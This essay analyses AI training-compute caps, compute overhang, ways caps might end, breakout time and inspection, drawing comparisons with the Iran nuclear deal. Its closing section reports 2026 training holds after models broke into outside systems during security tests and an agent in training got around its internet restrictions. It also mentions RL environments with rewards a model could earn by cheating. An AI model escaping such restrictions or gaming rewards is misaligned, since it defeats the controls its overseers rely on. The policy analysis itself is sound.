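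Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many methods that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. But *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that, with a particular recipe for the training settings, models of different sizes improve along the same curve after a simple rescaling, which makes it easier to plan a large run from smaller ones. A 4.6-fold increase in training compute would also be small compared with OpenAI's past increases, which were about 100-fold for each numbered generation of GPT before GPT-5.

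### When the rise would be sudden

Training compute would have to increase enormously to cause a large jump in capability on its own. At Ho and colleagues' average slope, matching one year of ordinary progress takes about 26 times the compute, and matching two years takes about 700 times. A company that normally used 8 percent of its chips for its largest run could increase its training compute about 55-fold after a three-year cap by using all of them, which would equal about 15 months of ordinary progress.

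A jump of a year or more is therefore possible only if a company diverts nearly all its chips from other work or the cap lasts long enough for a much larger stock of chips to build up. The company would also need enough unused data and training environments, and methods that still worked at the new scale. Otherwise, repeal would probably bring a few months of extra progress, spread over the time it takes to prepare and finish the first larger models.

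Even a few months of extra progress could matter if the last permitted model were almost able to do AI research by itself. The company could then run many copies of the new model to do that research, and later progress could be much faster than these figures imply. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow this acceleration but not stop it. Epoch AI is more doubtful, because if many algorithmic improvements help only in larger runs, the automated researchers would soon need more training compute too.

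## How a cap might end, and how much warning there would be

A few months of extra progress would be easier to handle if it were spread over several years than if it all came with the first training run after repeal. A government could relax the cap on a published schedule, or the cap could expire, be struck down by a court, or collapse along with an international agreement. It could also stay in force while someone secretly breaks it.

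### A planned relaxation

Suppose a cap of 1.5 times a year has been in force for three years while the chip stock grew 3.3-fold a year, so the overhang ratio is 10.6. Instead of removing the limit, the government lets the largest permitted run grow 5 times a year, its old rate. If the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold, the ratio after t years of release is

ratio = 10.6 × (3.3 ÷ 5)^t

The ratio falls to 1 after about 5.7 years (ln 10.6 ÷ ln(5 ÷ 3.3)). If the cap instead ended all at once, companies could use the whole 10.6-fold increase in their next training run.

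A release would probably not have to last that long. The chip stock would grow about 900-fold in 5.7 years if it grew 3.3-fold a year, and nobody could afford that on current trends. The table shows how many years the release takes if the stock grows more slowly after the release begins.

| Yearly growth of the chip stock during the release | Starting from a ratio of 10.6 | Starting from a ratio of 4.6 |
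|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 5.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 2.5 times | 3.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 2 times | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |

During the release, companies could use their own chips for larger runs each year, up to limits everyone would know in advance. But they would already own the chips for a much larger run, and the temptation to abandon the schedule would be greatest at the start. Abandoning it then would allow a 10.6-fold increase in training compute, equivalent to nearly nine months of ordinary progress on the capability scale used earlier. After three years of the 5.7-year release, the remaining 3.1-fold increase would be equivalent to about four months.

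A government would find it hard to resist that temptation if a rival country had no cap. Companies have the same problem. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is limited evidence about how a legal cap would hold up, because the promise bound only Anthropic and a law would bind its competitors too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry.

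Two rival governments could probably keep to a joint schedule only if each could check the other's largest training runs. Even then, lifting the cap slowly has a drawback, because in Gan's model more time spent with dangerous models adds risk unless safety researchers use that time well.

### Expiry and repeal

AI Impacts pointed out several ways a cap on training compute could end suddenly. The law might expire on a set date or when some condition is met. Legislators might change their minds about the danger, or panic about a foreign advance, as Americans did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. A court might also rule the law illegal.

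Once the cap ended, every company under it could use all its suitable chips at once. A debate in the legislature or a fixed expiry date would give both the public and the companies months or years of notice, so the companies could prepare early and start the large run on the day the cap ended. If a court ruling ended the cap unexpectedly, they might need weeks or months to prepare.

Legislators could reduce the danger of expiry by writing into the law that, if they don't renew the cap, the limit rises 5-fold a year until it no longer binds. The cap would then be relaxed on a planned schedule, though a court that struck down the whole law would strike down this provision too.

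### The collapse of an agreement

If an international agreement broke down, governments as well as companies could use the chips, and each government would fear that others had already started using them. A notice period might not help much. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which is long enough for a million H100-equivalents to complete three training runs of 10^27 FLOP.

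If a war between the United States and China ended the cap, a gradual release might be impossible to arrange. *The Closing Window* warns that such a war could prevent any negotiation over AI, while increasing the pressure on both countries to build more advanced systems.

Other countries would probably know about an open withdrawal immediately. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into each other's AI companies, where they could question staff and read work logs, code and records of chip use. It cites the inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. If a government expelled such inspectors, its rival would have a clear warning.

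Choussat and Khoja think the rival could still slow the other side's AI development through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. The first two would be less effective against a country with a large chip stock, because they restrict future supplies and the country would already have the chips it needed. Cyberattacks on training runs might cause delays, but they could also turn a failed agreement into a wider conflict.

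### Secret violation

A secret project could use only chips that inspectors had missed, or chips whose work it could misreport. It would have fewer chips than in an open withdrawal, but its rivals might not learn about the training run until it had finished. *The Closing Window* warns that governments that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that some might refuse to let inspectors into military data centers.

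To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips that companies declare, and look at satellite images and electricity use. This should work well against very large projects. But at the end of 2025, a 1 percent error in the count would have left out about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

Researchers may be harder to hide than chips. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, and *The Closing Window* suggests that others might notice if a government recruited many of the best for a secret project. This safeguard would weaken as AI systems took over more of the research.

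It is much better to discover a violation during the training run than afterwards. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can copy it easily, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long an actor needs to complete a prohibited training run after deciding to break the cap. Leaving out preparation, the formula is

breakout time = run size ÷ (chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization)

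A training run of 10^27 FLOP at 40 percent utilization takes about 289 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents and 29 days on a million. If inspectors took 60 days to notice a violation (an assumption for illustration), other governments would have more than seven months to respond before the slower run finished, but the faster run would have finished a month before anyone noticed it.

A growing chip stock therefore shortens the warning even if inspectors track the same share of chips. The next table assumes that the world's stock starts at 20 million H100-equivalents and grows 2.5-fold a year, and that a violator can always gather 1 percent of it. The last column is for a training run whose compute starts at 10^27 FLOP and grows 1.5-fold a year with the cap.

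| Years | Chips available to the violator, H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 10^27 FLOP | Time for a run that grows with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 145 days | 145 days |
| 1 | 500,000 | 58 days | 87 days |
| 2 | 1.25 million | 23 days | 52 days |
| 3 | 3.1 million | 9 days | 31 days |

In the last column, breakout time falls by a factor of 4.6 over three years, as the overhang ratio rises by the same factor. To keep breakout time at 145 days, inspectors would have to reduce the missing share from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent.

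Better algorithms would shorten the time further by reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Preparation would add time, perhaps weeks or months, and extra chips would do little to speed up that work. A violator with millions of chips could spend longer preparing for the training run than carrying it out.

### The comparison with Iran

The idea of breakout time comes from nuclear arms control. Negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran wanted the country to need at least a year to produce enough material for a nuclear bomb. The agreement limited how many centrifuges Iran could use to enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep. If Iran expelled the inspectors and used all its equipment, other governments would still have about a year to respond.

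The same test applied to AI has to include chips that inspectors already know about, because a government or company could use them to break the cap openly. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 17 days. To guarantee that a run of that size would take at least a year, no single actor could control more than about 79,000 H100-equivalents. A growth cap alone cannot guarantee this because it does not limit the number of chips, as the limit on centrifuges does for centrifuges. Governments would also need to limit the chips or put them under joint control.

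Some supporters of an AI pause would cap AI at a level from which it would take a set amount of time to build a dangerous system. One proposal asks for two to three years. Estimates of this time are so uncertain that an estimated three years might really be one, and an estimated one year might be four months. Governments could allow stronger models if they allowed fewer chips, and vice versa. If a much better algorithm leaked, governments would have to tighten one of the two limits.

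This approach fits a growth cap poorly because permitted models get stronger every year. A later violator starts closer to the dangerous level and has more chips to reach it.

AI also differs from uranium enrichment in ways that make breakout time harder to estimate. Each additional pound of enriched uranium takes about the same work, but a better AI model can help researchers build the next one, so progress may be fastest near the end. Iran also had no bomb when it signed, whereas AI companies already have very capable models and a huge stock of chips. If those models are already too close to dangerous capabilities, restoring a breakout time of two years might require deleting them, and it would be hard to prove that no copies remain.

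The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the next year, openly rather than in a secret dash for a bomb. A long breakout time gives governments time to respond, but it does not stop a government from leaving the agreement.

### The training holds of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. OpenAI paused again in September, when an AI agent in training got around its internet restrictions. These pauses are the closest recent examples of frontier developers stopping and restarting work while keeping their chips.

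OpenAI described its summer holds in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its restart in *Path to Astra* (2026). For the September pause, IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's later post. The table combines these sources with Anthropic's account of its own holds.

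| Company | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Work continued under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted, but some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | 11 days in September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October |
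| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Not stated | Evaluations had resumed by 31 August |

None of these holds stopped all work. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations in August, and neither company reported stopping pre-training that summer. The September hold was broader, but OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether training without tools also stopped. OpenAI said it would never resume training the model that had got around the restrictions.

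There seems to be no public evidence that either company caught up unusually fast afterwards. New models appeared soon after the summer holds, but *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had probably finished training well before its release. We can therefore learn little from its release about what happened once training resumed.

Holds this short could hardly have produced a visible jump. If a company's chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 3.6 percent in two weeks. At the rate used earlier, that much extra training compute is worth about four days of ordinary progress. A gain that small would be hidden by the effects of new data, better methods and ordinary delays.

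The companies also restarted under conditions that made training slower or more expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it checked. After the September hold, OpenAI blocked frontier training runs from accessing the internet, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported.

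Some work done during a hold could improve later training for reasons unrelated to chips. In April, before these incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults such as broken tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating, and put them back only after repairs. If progress had sped up after that freeze, it would have been hard to tell whether cleaner environments or extra chips were the cause.

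The holds show how quickly training can restart when the chips and staff are in place. OpenAI needed 11 days in September, which it spent looking for and fixing security flaws rather than assembling hardware. A company that had to convert inference sites for a much larger run would probably need longer.

Without inspectors, outsiders may not know that a developer has resumed training until the developer announces it. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and announced it four days later. After the September hold, it resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In those 22 days, a million H100-equivalents could have completed about three quarters of a run of 10^27 FLOP.
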